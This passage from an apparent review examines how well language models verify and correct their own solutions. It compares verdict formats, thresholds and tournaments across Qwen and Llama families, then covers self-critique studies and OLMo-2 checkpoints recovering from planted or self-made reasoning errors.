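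One verdict is therefore a reasonable substitute for the average in large models. If small models' verdicts vary more, averaging several verdicts would raise small models' gaps most and flatten the slope with compute. Song and colleagues left this for future work. The published trend may partly reflect that larger models judge more consistently, which helps when a user asks only once but matters less when asking again takes little compute.

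### The harder problems

Song and colleagues plot MATH results for four model families (Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 2) but give no table. As on GSM8K, they report that the relative gap rises with compute under chain-of-thought scoring, while the absolute gap shows no clear trend. The relative gaps look smaller than on GSM8K for the two families whose plot scales are easiest to compare. The Llama 2 scale is marked up to 4% for MATH and 15% for GSM8K, and the Qwen-1.5 scale is marked up to 10% for MATH and 30% for GSM8K.

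The trend also appears on MATH, a harder benchmark, so it is less likely to be a quirk of GSM8K. The evidence still covers little beyond school and competition mathematics, where a model can recheck each step of a written solution. Without published values, readers can't repeat the slope calculation for MATH or check how close the points lie to a line. The values for Qwen-2.5 would have been especially useful, because it is the newest Qwen family in the study and appears only in the MATH results.

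### Has anyone repeated it?

No later study seems to have refitted the curve on a new set of base models. Song and colleagues call their analysis primarily observational and their findings preliminary, and they suggest a more extensive study of the scaling law. Most follow-up research cites the trend but tests a related question.

The closest comparison is by Lu and colleagues, who measured 21 post-trained models as verifiers on several datasets. Larger models gave more accurate verdicts and rejected fewer correct solutions. Their false positive rates, or how often they accepted wrong solutions, were less regular and often rose with size. A filter's benefit depends on both kinds of error, which is one reason verifier gain did not track size as closely as accuracy did.

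*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models of different sizes on their own comparisons between pairs of answers, using tasks with no checkable solution, such as writing fiction. The trained models' win rate against their base models rose steadily with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The paper presents this as consistent with larger models judging better, but it would also happen if larger models learned more from feedback of the same quality.

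*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that the gains from training on self-checked solutions did not rise steadily with model size. It trained three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on solutions that each had generated and checked itself. All three improved on average in mathematics, science and coding, but the smallest got slightly worse on one difficult benchmark, falling from 12.3 to 11.4. The paper suggests that small models may struggle to produce or recognise good solutions, while larger ones may already solve many of the training questions. Larger models would then again have less room for improvement, this time in what they can learn from training.

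*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports Song and colleagues' idea of a minimum ability for very small models. A post-trained Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters did not improve by revising its own work. Small models rejected too many correct solutions when checking and often made correct solutions wrong when revising. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. The paper notes that other researchers have improved models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so any threshold must depend on the task and the model family.

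A proper refit would need more models per family, several verdicts per solution, and harder problems than GSM8K. Yang and colleagues report that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 base model already scores 89.5% on GSM8K in their own test, and the relative gap can't be measured on a problem once a model gets every sampled solution right.

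## How does the way of asking for a verdict change the trend?

The nearly log-linear rise in the relative gap was measured with one format, chain-of-thought scoring. Song and colleagues also had the same base models judge GSM8K solutions in three other formats, and the curves look quite different. In one of these formats, a 14-billion-parameter model does far worse than a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family.

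### Four formats

Take the babysitting problem, where the correct pay is $10, and suppose one solution adds an imaginary bonus and arrives at $15.

For a one-token verdict, the prompt contains the problem, the solution and an instruction to answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". A program reads the model's probabilities for the two words, without the model writing anything. If the probability is 0.3 for "Correct" and 0.5 for "Incorrect", the solution's score is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. The program keeps the top-scoring fifth of the solutions to each problem.

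For a reasoned binary verdict, the model writes up to 50 words of reasoning, perhaps noting that the problem mentions no bonus, and then answers "incorrect". For a reasoned score, the format used for the main trend, the model does the same but ends with a number, such as 2 out of 10.

In a knockout tournament, the prompt contains both the $10 solution and the $15 solution, and the model writes a brief justification and then picks the better one. The model then compares the winner with the winner of another pair. After five rounds, one solution in 32 remains, or four of the original 128.

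These formats also keep different shares of the solutions. The tournament keeps 3%, the one-token filter keeps 20%, and the reasoned score probably keeps most of them. The instructions differ too, since every prompt except the one-token prompt tells the model to look for a set phrase that introduces the final answer.

A written verdict also carries less information than a probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes or no as a one-bit version of the underlying probability that loses most of the ranking among solutions. For example, solutions with scores of 0.6 and 0.95 can both be labeled "correct".

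### The same models, four curves

For the seven Qwen-1.5 models, Song and colleagues' relative gaps on GSM8K were, in percent:

| Parameters | One-token verdict (top fifth) | Reasoned binary verdict | Reasoned score (8 or more) | Tournament (five rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.60 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| 1.8 billion | 4.01 | 4.45 | 3.10 | −0.39 |
| 4 billion | 9.31 | 8.22 | 6.92 | 5.24 |
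| 7 billion | 15.84 | 14.06 | 5.50 | 10.26 |
| 14 billion | −15.54 | 7.77 | 8.00 | 12.19 |
| 32 billion | −6.67 | 15.31 | 8.40 | −4.55 |
| 72 billion | 18.65 | 21.82 | 14.96 | 32.06 |

With one-token verdicts, the relative gap rises steadily up to 7 billion parameters, drops sharply at 14 billion and recovers only at 72 billion. With tournaments, it is negative at 32 billion parameters but reaches the highest value in the table at 72 billion. With reasoned scores, it stays positive from 1.8 billion parameters up.

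The other families only partly follow this pattern. Across all 35 same-family pairs, the larger model has the larger relative gap in 34 pairs with reasoned scores and in 33 with reasoned binary verdicts, but in only 26 with one-token verdicts and 25 with tournaments. Eight of the nine exceptions for one-token verdicts involve the 14- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, so the other pairs mostly follow the trend in that format. The exceptions for tournaments are more widespread. The largest Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Yi-1.5 models all did worse in tournaments than smaller models in their families.

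The format changes the slope too, though less than the published numbers suggest. The one-token relative gaps seem to come from a different calculation, the average gap divided by the average room for improvement. Llama 2 is convenient for checking how much this matters, because its largest model used ten times the compute of its smallest. The last column applies the one-token calculation to every format:

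| Format | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 70 billion | Rise (points) | Rise, calculated alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token verdict | 2.49% | 9.52% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reasoned binary verdict | 0.25% | 13.77% | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Reasoned score | 0.39% | 12.22% | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| Tournament | 1.91% | 18.57% | 16.7 | 9.9 |

In the published numbers, the slope with tournaments is more than twice the slope with one-token verdicts. When calculated the same way, the slopes are between 6.4 and 9.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. The same recalculation for Qwen-1.5 lowers most of the figures for the other three formats, but the dips still occur at the same models.

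### What goes wrong at 14 billion parameters

In the 14-billion-parameter model's one-token verdicts, solutions with fairly high scores were correct more often than average, but those with the highest scores were correct less often. Overall, 63.9% of its solutions were correct, compared with 58.3% of the top-scoring fifth and 61.8% of the top 30%. About 69% of the tenth just below the top fifth must therefore have been correct. The 32-billion-parameter model has a milder version of the same problem, with 68.3% correct in the top fifth and about 73.5% in the next tenth.

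This explains why the threshold matters so much for these models. When the program instead kept every solution that scored at least 0.7, the relative gaps became positive, at 6.52% and 5.78%. That filter mainly removes low-scoring solutions, and it doesn't depend on how the model ranks the highest-scoring ones.

It's not clear what the overrated solutions have in common. Song and colleagues cite research that found one-token verdicts unreliable, especially in small models, but the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models didn't have this problem. The drop is also too large to be chance. The average gap was −5.6 points, and if the gap had a standard deviation of 30 points across problems, the standard error over 1,320 problems would be about 0.8 points.

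In general, the gap from one-token verdicts and tournaments rises and then falls as the filter gets stricter, while the gap from reasoned scores keeps rising. Song and colleagues found that the best threshold for each format was the same for most models, and they used those thresholds for their main results. They suggest finding the threshold on a small model and reusing it on a large one, but warn that it may not carry over to another task. With one-token verdicts, reusing the threshold would have worked badly for Qwen-1.5 even from 7 to 14 billion parameters.

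### Why tournaments swing so widely

A knockout repeats the same judgment, so small tendencies build up. Let a be the share of correct solutions in a round, and q the chance that a correct solution beats a wrong one. If the pairs are random, the share in the next round is

a′ = a + a(1 − a)(2q − 1).

Starting from 50% correct, a model with q = 0.55 reaches 62% after five rounds of the tournament, while a model with q = 0.45 falls to 38%. Both models are close to guessing, but their final scores differ by 24 points.

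A model can also pick solutions by their position in the prompt. If the order is random, this pushes q towards 0.5 and the gap towards zero. Song and colleagues found that models preferred the first solution 56% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points across models and rounds. They saw no critical bias, but a few models could still have a strong preference even when the average is near one half.

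Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) show how strong position bias can be in *The Format is the Filter*. They had three models judge chatbot responses by other models, and sometimes entered the same response twice, so that "tie" was the only sensible verdict. DeepSeek and Qwen models called a tie at least 95% of the time. A 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model did so only 42% of the time and mostly favoured the first position. In a tournament with a fixed order, Nemotron picked the first of four responses 67.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

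The 32-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model did poorly in the tournament, with an absolute gap of −1.03 points. With four solutions left per problem, chance alone gives a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, so the true gap may well be zero. The fall from 3.16 points at 14 billion parameters is too large to be chance, but a position bias in the larger model could explain it without any loss of mathematical judgment. Song and colleagues report the bias only as an average, so this explanation is untested.

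### Requiring several formats to agree

The scores a model gives in different formats correlate only weakly. Song and colleagues found the highest correlations among versions of the one-token verdict and between the two reasoned formats. They also found that filtering with one-token verdicts tends to push accuracy on a problem towards 0% or 100%, while filtering with the reasoned formats slightly improves accuracy on most problems.

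If two formats make different mistakes, a filter that requires both to accept a solution should work better than either alone. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and each format accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Filtering with one format raises the share of correct solutions from 50% to 60%. If the formats' errors are independent, both accept 81% of correct solutions and 36% of wrong ones, which raises the share to 69%. The second format adds nothing if the two always make the same errors.

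Real models fall in between. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, the gap was 2.36 points with reasoned binary verdicts, 1.97 with reasoned scores and 3.35 when an answer had to pass both. Requiring both gave a larger gap than either format alone in 19 of the 21 models. A stricter filter alone does not explain the gain, since raising the score threshold from 8 to 9 lifted the Qwen-2 model's gap only to 2.08. Part of the gain could still come from asking twice, because each format contributed a single noisy verdict. Song and colleagues did not test this by combining two verdicts in the same format.

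However, an ensemble can't make up for a format that wrongly rejects correct solutions, because requiring agreement only removes solutions and never restores them. With all three formats (one-token, reasoned binary and reasoned score), the gap was −5.60 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model and −2.00 for the 32-billion one. Ensembles also don't make the trend smoother. For Qwen-2, the three formats together removed about 4%, 15%, 23% and 20% of the average room for improvement, from the smallest model to the largest.

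### Options, examples and other samples

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that small changes in format affect calibration. In their multiple-choice tests, where other people had written the options, models were better calibrated when they only had to give an option's letter than when they had to write out the whole option. With lettered options, calibration also improved with model size in almost all cases.

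Calibration got much worse and accuracy fell sharply on the MMLU exam questions when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help. With this option, a model has to decide whether the best of the other answers is good enough, as well as which one is best.

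When the same researchers presented one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near 0 and 1. So the model seems able to judge an answer on its own merits, and the phrase "none of the above" seems to have caused much of the earlier failure. The two tests aren't equally hard, though, because the true/false version paired each correct option with a randomly chosen wrong one.

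Solved examples helped more when models judged their own answers, mostly by improving calibration. The standard prompt, the first one the researchers tried, contained six example judgments. With it, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones but was often close to 50%. Using twenty examples from the task itself instead made the probabilities much more accurate and changed AUROC less. Scaling curves for the Brier score, or for accuracy among answers with P(True) above 0.5, therefore depend heavily on the examples, more than curves for AUROC do. For GSM8K and HumanEval, the standard prompt seemed to give higher accuracy above 0.5 than the twenty examples did, possibly because the answers are long.

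Adding the five "brainstormed" answers to the prompt clearly improved P(True) on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but did less for code and written mathematics. A model can use repetition as evidence when the same short answer appears twice in the list, but two correct programs rarely match word for word. Kadavath and colleagues note that this resembles majority voting, which may explain some of the gain. If so, P(True) with comparison samples would improve with model size partly because larger models give the right answer more often, even if they were no better at judging answers.

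### Two answers side by side

More recent work suggests that models can tell their solutions apart better than separate scores show. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had post-trained models score their own solutions on the same 1-to-10 scale, either one at a time or two at a time. With 16 solutions to each problem, choosing by paired scores instead of separate ones raised GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% on CodeContests programming problems, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 39.4% to 46.1%. The advantage remained when both methods used the same number of model calls.

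In one example, only four of the 16 programs were correct, but the Qwen3 model gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10. The program chosen by separate scores was one of those 12, and it worked on small inputs but was too slow for large ones. This weakness was easier to see when the program was compared with a faster one. Scoring in pairs also worked on real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 bugs, then judged them using only the bug report and the code changes, without test results. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by separate scores solved 28.3%, and choosing by paired scores solved 33.3%.

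In Singh and colleagues' tournament, a solution can lose a comparison without being eliminated, unlike in Song and colleagues' knockout. Each solution is compared with several others, and a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. This may partly explain why Singh and colleagues found steadier gains, although their models were also newer and post-trained.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can prefer one of two responses it scores equally. GPT-5 scored chatbot responses by other models from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different values, so many responses tied. For 3,662 tied pairs whose reference ratings differed, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly. It nearly always chose one, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

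Comparing two solutions can also show where an error might be. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) argue that models often overlook mistakes but can recognise them once pointed to their location, and that two solutions usually diverge at or near a mistake. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions per problem and judge each one repeatedly. When the best solutions disagreed but had almost equal scores, the model compared them in pairs. On 500 MATH problems, separate verdicts alone solved 457, slightly fewer than the 460 solved by majority vote, and adding the comparisons raised the total to 467. The top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90%, so separate verdicts barely distinguished them.

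Zhao and colleagues also had the model rewrite each solution as a formal proof before judging it. On AIME competition problems, the model then wrongly rejected 7% of correct solutions and accepted 7% of wrong ones, compared with 11% and 12% without the rewriting. This shows that the form of the answer can matter as well as the form of the verdict, though the test covered only six AIME problems and the difference on MATH was smaller.

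Comparison doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, all written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested other models on them. If a program uses separate verdicts to choose from a pair and breaks ties at random, its accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. That gives a fair baseline for direct comparison:

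| Model | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | Choice by separate verdicts | Choice by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking Flash | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | 84.5% |

Only one of these older models did clearly better by comparing, and GPT-4o did worse than chance. For most of them, the judgment itself was the difficult part. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) found a similar split among models trained specifically to choose between options. Scoring the options separately worked much better on one selection task (62.6% against 41.6%), while considering them together worked better for choosing software tools.

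### Missing ability or poor elicitation?

A flat curve may mean that larger models are no better at judging, or that the format fails to draw out their ability, which is often called poor elicitation. A clearly positive gap in any format is evidence of some ability, but a gap of zero in one format is weak evidence about the others. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model gained from reasoned scores, reasoned binary verdicts and tournaments, so it could clearly judge its own solutions, and its collapse with one-token verdicts was a failure of elicitation.

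There is stronger evidence that the smallest Qwen-1.5 model lacks the ability, because it gained almost nothing in any of the four formats, though another prompt might do better. The smallest Qwen-2 model, also with 0.5 billion parameters, would have looked just as incapable if Song and colleagues had used only reasoned binary verdicts, which gave it a gap of 0.21 points. With one-token verdicts, its gap was 3.39 points. It could partly tell right solutions from wrong ones, but lost that ability when it had to write a justification first.

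Poor elicitation can therefore make a trend steeper as well as flatter. From the smallest Qwen-2 model to the largest, the relative gap, calculated the same way, rises from 0.3% to 13.7% with reasoned binary verdicts and from 4.6% to 13.0% with one-token verdicts. The two formats differ mainly for the smallest model. Part of the steeper rise occurs because larger models are better at following the instructions and writing a useful justification. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) similarly found that weaker models are more sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so using a single fixed prompt may put small models at a disadvantage.

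Taking each model's best format reduces the problem. For Qwen-1.5, the highest relative gaps among the four formats are 0.6%, 4.5%, 9.3%, 15.8%, 12.2%, 15.3% and 32.1%, from the smallest model to the largest. The gap still rises with compute overall, and the collapse at 14 billion parameters becomes a small dip. These values are somewhat too high because picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones. Picking them also requires the answer key. A cleaner test would choose the format and threshold for each model on one set of problems and measure the gap on another.

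## Do models find and correct their own mistakes better as pretraining proceeds?

A model that gives a wrong answer a low score may still be unable to point to the mistake or fix it. Researchers first studied these abilities by having models criticize finished answers. More recently, they gave partly trained models faulty reasoning to continue.

### Criticising summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned five OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary says a story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it should mention that the setting is a video game. People judged whether the criticisms were helpful.

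In one study, larger models more often wrote a helpful criticism of their own flawed summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. People found nothing wrong with fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and more than 30% of those from the strongest. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers and alphabetising words, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. They also did not measure it against pretraining compute. Because the five models had different pretraining data, the researchers ranked them by their loss after fine-tuning. All five models had learned from criticisms written by people.

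Saunders and colleagues also asked whether models detect more flaws than they can explain. Let G be the average quality of a single answer. Let D be the quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed. Let C be the quality when the model writes and criticises two answers, and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid criticism.

D − G measures much the same thing as Song and colleagues' generation–verification gap, because the two answers being compared respond to the same question. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *a*, even a perfect choice between two answers raises its accuracy by only *a* × (1 − *a*), which is at most 25 percentage points. D − C is the quality lost by relying on the model's criticisms instead of its verdicts.

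D and C both beat G except where models could not do the task at all, and on summaries their advantage may have grown slightly with scale. D also beat C on summaries by about the same amount at every scale, so the larger models may still have detected flaws that they did not state. On addition and reading comprehension, C beat D, possibly because a person checks each criticism, so a model can offer one it is unsure of without penalty if it is false.

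Larger models could also improve their summaries by revising them, while the smallest could not. Writing a criticism before revising helped only if the model wrote several and worked from the one it rated most helpful.

### Does self-critique appear only at large scale?

In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models can critique answers at all. They collected 3,234 answers to questions from GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA, half of them correct, so guessing gives 50%. Google's PaLM 2 base models had written the answers, and the researchers picked ones that were hard to judge. For mathematics and TruthfulQA, they chose questions on which the right answer and the most common wrong answer came up about equally often, and used that wrong answer. For code, they chose programs that passed most but not all of the tests. Each model saw worked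 examples, wrote an analysis of the answer and then judged it correct or incorrect.

Small and medium-sized models judged answers about as well as guessing would in mathematics (GSM8K), TruthfulQA and code. Only the largest PaLM 2 model did clearly better on mathematics and TruthfulQA, and even it reached just 54.14% on code. When the PaLM 2 models judged their own answers, accuracy rose with model size on GSM8K but not on TruthfulQA or code. Luo and colleagues concluded that critique is an emergent ability, one that small models lack and large models have.

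Their test could make a gradual improvement look sudden. Because half of the answers were correct, a model that accepts nearly everything scores about 50%, even if its probabilities rank the answers well. Kadavath and colleagues, who used the probabilities, saw P(True) improve more gradually. The selection also removed the easy cases on which a small model might have shown some ability to judge answers. Song and colleagues, who did not select cases this way, found a small positive gap on GSM8K for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

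Even weak self-critique improved accuracy slightly. The largest PaLM 2 model solved 91.3% of GSM8K problems by majority vote among 64 solutions. When the vote was close, Luo and colleagues removed the solutions that the model judged incorrect and counted the rest. Accuracy rose to 92.7%, eliminating about a sixth of the errors. For GPT-4, the same procedure raised accuracy from 95.8% to 96.2%.

### Following single training runs

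Both of these studies compare finished models. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI, 2025) instead followed models through pretraining. It used OLMo-2, a family whose developers publish checkpoints, or copies of a model saved partway through training. The study tested 19 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, 10 of the 13-billion and 11 of the 32-billion. Pretraining compute ranged from about 1.6 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs. Unlike in the Llama 2 family, the model's size stays the same within each run, so compute rises only because the model has trained on more tokens.

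Shah and colleagues gave each checkpoint a question and some faulty reasoning, followed by the word "Wait,". The checkpoint continued the text, and a program graded its final answer. They count a correct answer as reflection, whether or not the text mentions a mistake. They also used another model, DeepSeek-V3, to identify continuations that explicitly recognised an error. Compared with human labels, DeepSeek-V3 was almost always right when it identified one, but it missed between 24% and 39% of them.

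Some of the faulty reasoning was planted, usually by having a stronger model corrupt a correct solution. In one GSM8K problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution correctly calculates $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but gives the total as $80. Continuing from this solution, an early 7-billion-parameter checkpoint wrote that it had forgotten the mechanic and gave the correct total of $230.

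In the tests on the model's own errors, each checkpoint continued from its own failed attempt, followed by "Wait,". In one problem, a man has an hour to get to the airport, needs 30 minutes to finish a book and then travels for 10 minutes, and the model must work out how early he arrives. The last 13-billion-parameter checkpoint first answered 30 minutes. After "Wait,", it subtracted the travel time and gave the correct answer, 20 minutes.

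The six task sets were BIG-Bench Hard, which is a collection of reasoning puzzles; two CRUXEval sets, in which the model works out a program's input from its output or the output from the input; GSM8K; GSM8K-Platinum, which is a cleaned-up version of GSM8K; and TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the researchers planted a misleading passage with a wrong answer instead of the faulty chain of reasoning they used in the other sets.

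The table lists how many of the 40 checkpoints recovered at least once, along with correlations with the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 is a perfect upward line and 0 is no linear trend. The last column is for how often checkpoints explicitly recognised an error, whether or not they then corrected it.

| Task set | Planted: checkpoints | Planted: accuracy | Own: checkpoints | Own: accuracy | Own: explicit recognition |
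|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40 | 0.73 | 35 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| CRUXEval, input | 31 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CRUXEval, output | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 40 | 0.84 | 28 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA | 40 | 0.72 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Models recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of task set and checkpoint, and the correlation between accuracy and log compute averaged 0.76. They recovered from at least one of their own errors in only 154 combinations, and the correlation averaged about 0.36. The paper's introduction gives the 0.76 figure just after both counts, but it applies only to planted errors.

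A checkpoint needs only one recovery to pass, which is a very low bar. GSM8K-Platinum has 8,223 planted errors, so a checkpoint that recovered from one in a thousand would almost certainly pass. All nine failures were on CRUXEval's input task, which has the fewest planted errors, at 605. The correlations measure how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a rise from 1% to 2% can have the same correlation as a rise from 10% to 60%. The six task sets are also not independent, because the two versions of GSM8K share most of their problems and both CRUXEval tasks use the same programs.

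Even so, the result for planted errors is fairly robust. It holds on every task set, and among six Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models also recovered from planted errors more often.

### Noticing errors or objecting more often?

Models' explicit recognition of their own errors rose with compute much more consistently than accuracy did, with an average correlation of about 0.72. On CRUXEval's input task, Shah and colleagues saw checkpoints explicitly recognise their errors well before they learned to correct them, and suggest this is the natural order.

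However, an objection is weak evidence that a model has found the error. In one of the paper's examples, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint miscalculated an employee's salary. After "Wait,", it questioned what the 10% raise was a percentage of, redid the calculation and got the same wrong number.

The experiment included only faulty reasoning, so a model that always objected after "Wait," would have a perfect recognition rate. The rate could also rise during pretraining just because the model learned how people usually continue after that word. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the checkpoints on correct reasoning too and count how often they wrongly object.

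Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, describe such a test. They take the opening steps of a correct solution and make a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continues both versions, and a program checks whether a word such as "wait" or "actually" appears within two sentences. If H is the share of faulty versions that trigger such a word and F is the share of correct ones that do, the model's sensitivity is

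d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose an early checkpoint objects to 50% of faulty versions and 30% of correct ones, and a later checkpoint to 80% and 60%. In a test with only faulty reasoning, this would look like a large improvement. But d′ rises only from 0.52 to 0.59, so the later checkpoint is mostly just quicker to object. Without the false alarms, the OLMo-2 results could reflect either change.

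### How much does "Wait," give away?

The word "Wait," is itself a hint, since people rarely write it after a step they are happy with. To test how much this matters, Shah and colleagues tried two other endings on GSM8K-Platinum's planted errors. The first stopped after the faulty reasoning, and the second added "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy rose with pretraining even without any hint, which is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on the word. But accuracy was much higher with the second ending.

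Results with "Wait," alone fell in between, and the researchers found that they fit a simple formula:

accuracy = e × A_told + (1 − e) × A_none.

Here e is how often the model explicitly recognises an error after "Wait,". A_told is its accuracy when the prompt includes an admission of a mistake, and A_none is its accuracy when the prompt contains no such hint and the model does not explicitly recognise an error. Once a model has recognised an error, it is about as accurate as if it had been told that the reasoning was wrong.

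Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect in 14 post-trained models that had no special training in reasoning. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, and compared how often the model reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in its own response ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The self-correction blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning that models corrected an error in their own response only about a third as often as the same error in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. A model may therefore be able to correct a mistake but not do so unless something prompts it to check its answer.

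Base models rarely reconsider their reasoning without a prompt. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Emergence to Control* that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model did so in only about 0.6% of its answers to MATH problems. When they gave it reasoning from a post-trained version of the same model, cut off just before the word "wait", the base model reconsidered in 18.6% of cases. It may partly have been imitating the style of that text, which often included reconsideration.

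How often a model writes "wait" unprompted may depend more on its training text than on compute. In Kou and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics, OLMo-3 wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, which added examples of written reasoning. The OLMo-2 checkpoints therefore show what models can do when prompted, but provide little evidence of whether they would check their work on their own.

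### Judging the old answer or solving the problem again

A model can recover from an error without noticing it, by ignoring the faulty text and solving the problem again. A model that became better at solving problems would therefore recover more often, even if it became no better at spotting mistakes. Suppose a model explicitly recognises 30% of errors, and reaches the right answer 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the error. If its accuracy after recognising an error rises from 20% to 60%, its overall accuracy rises from 13% to 25%, even though it still recognises only 30% of errors.

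Shah and colleagues compared different hints, but did not compare recovery from planted errors with how often each checkpoint solved the same problems from scratch. If both rose at the same rate, the planted-error trend would mostly reflect improvement in mathematics and programming. There is some evidence against this. On GSM8K-Platinum, recoveries in which the model explicitly recognized the error became more common with compute (a correlation of 0.86), while other recoveries showed no trend (−0.01). But a model that explicitly recognizes errors more often has fewer chances to recover without doing so, so this pattern could appear even if better problem-solving caused the whole improvement.

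For some questions, a model can correct a wrong answer without solving the problem again. Seven of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard have only two possible answers, so switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) shows that a model's ability to correct its mistakes can differ from its ability to detect them. Li had three chat models solve 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then asked each model whether its wrong solutions contained an error. In a separate prompt, Li asked each model to check the same solutions and correct any mistakes.

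| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 errors but had detected only 15 when asked directly, so it corrected at least 28 that it hadn't detected. It probably fixed many of these by working through the problem again. GPT-3.5 Turbo detected most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter.

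DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes, such as misreading a problem instead of slipping in a calculation. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models' errors are harder to detect. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and the 95% interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which overlaps with the intervals for both other models. The three models also come from different developers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compute.

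In one test, Shah and colleagues planted faulty reasoning on GSM8K-Platinum problems and measured the probabilities a checkpoint then assigned to two final answers, the correct one and the wrong one that followed from the reasoning. The checkpoint didn't have to generate a continuation. Checkpoints generally gave the wrong answer a higher probability, but the gap shrank during pretraining and nearly disappeared in some checkpoints with 32 billion parameters. The prompt contained no hint such as "Wait,", so the improvement can't be a learned response to that word. It could still come from better problem-solving, because a model that can work out the right answer will also assign it a higher probability.

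### Questions that every checkpoint failed

Tests that use a model's own errors come closest to measuring self-verification, but they also provide the least evidence. To compare checkpoints on the same questions, Shah and colleagues kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had answered incorrectly. For the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models, respectively, this left 712, 988 and 588 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, but only 113, 106 and 50 from GSM8K-Platinum and 41, 83 and 51 from TriviaQA. With 50 questions, correcting one more answer changes accuracy by two percentage points.

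This much noise would weaken the correlations even if the underlying trend were strong. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because BIG-Bench Hard has the largest question sets and a correlation of only 0.44, while CRUXEval's input task has far fewer questions and a correlation of 0.69.

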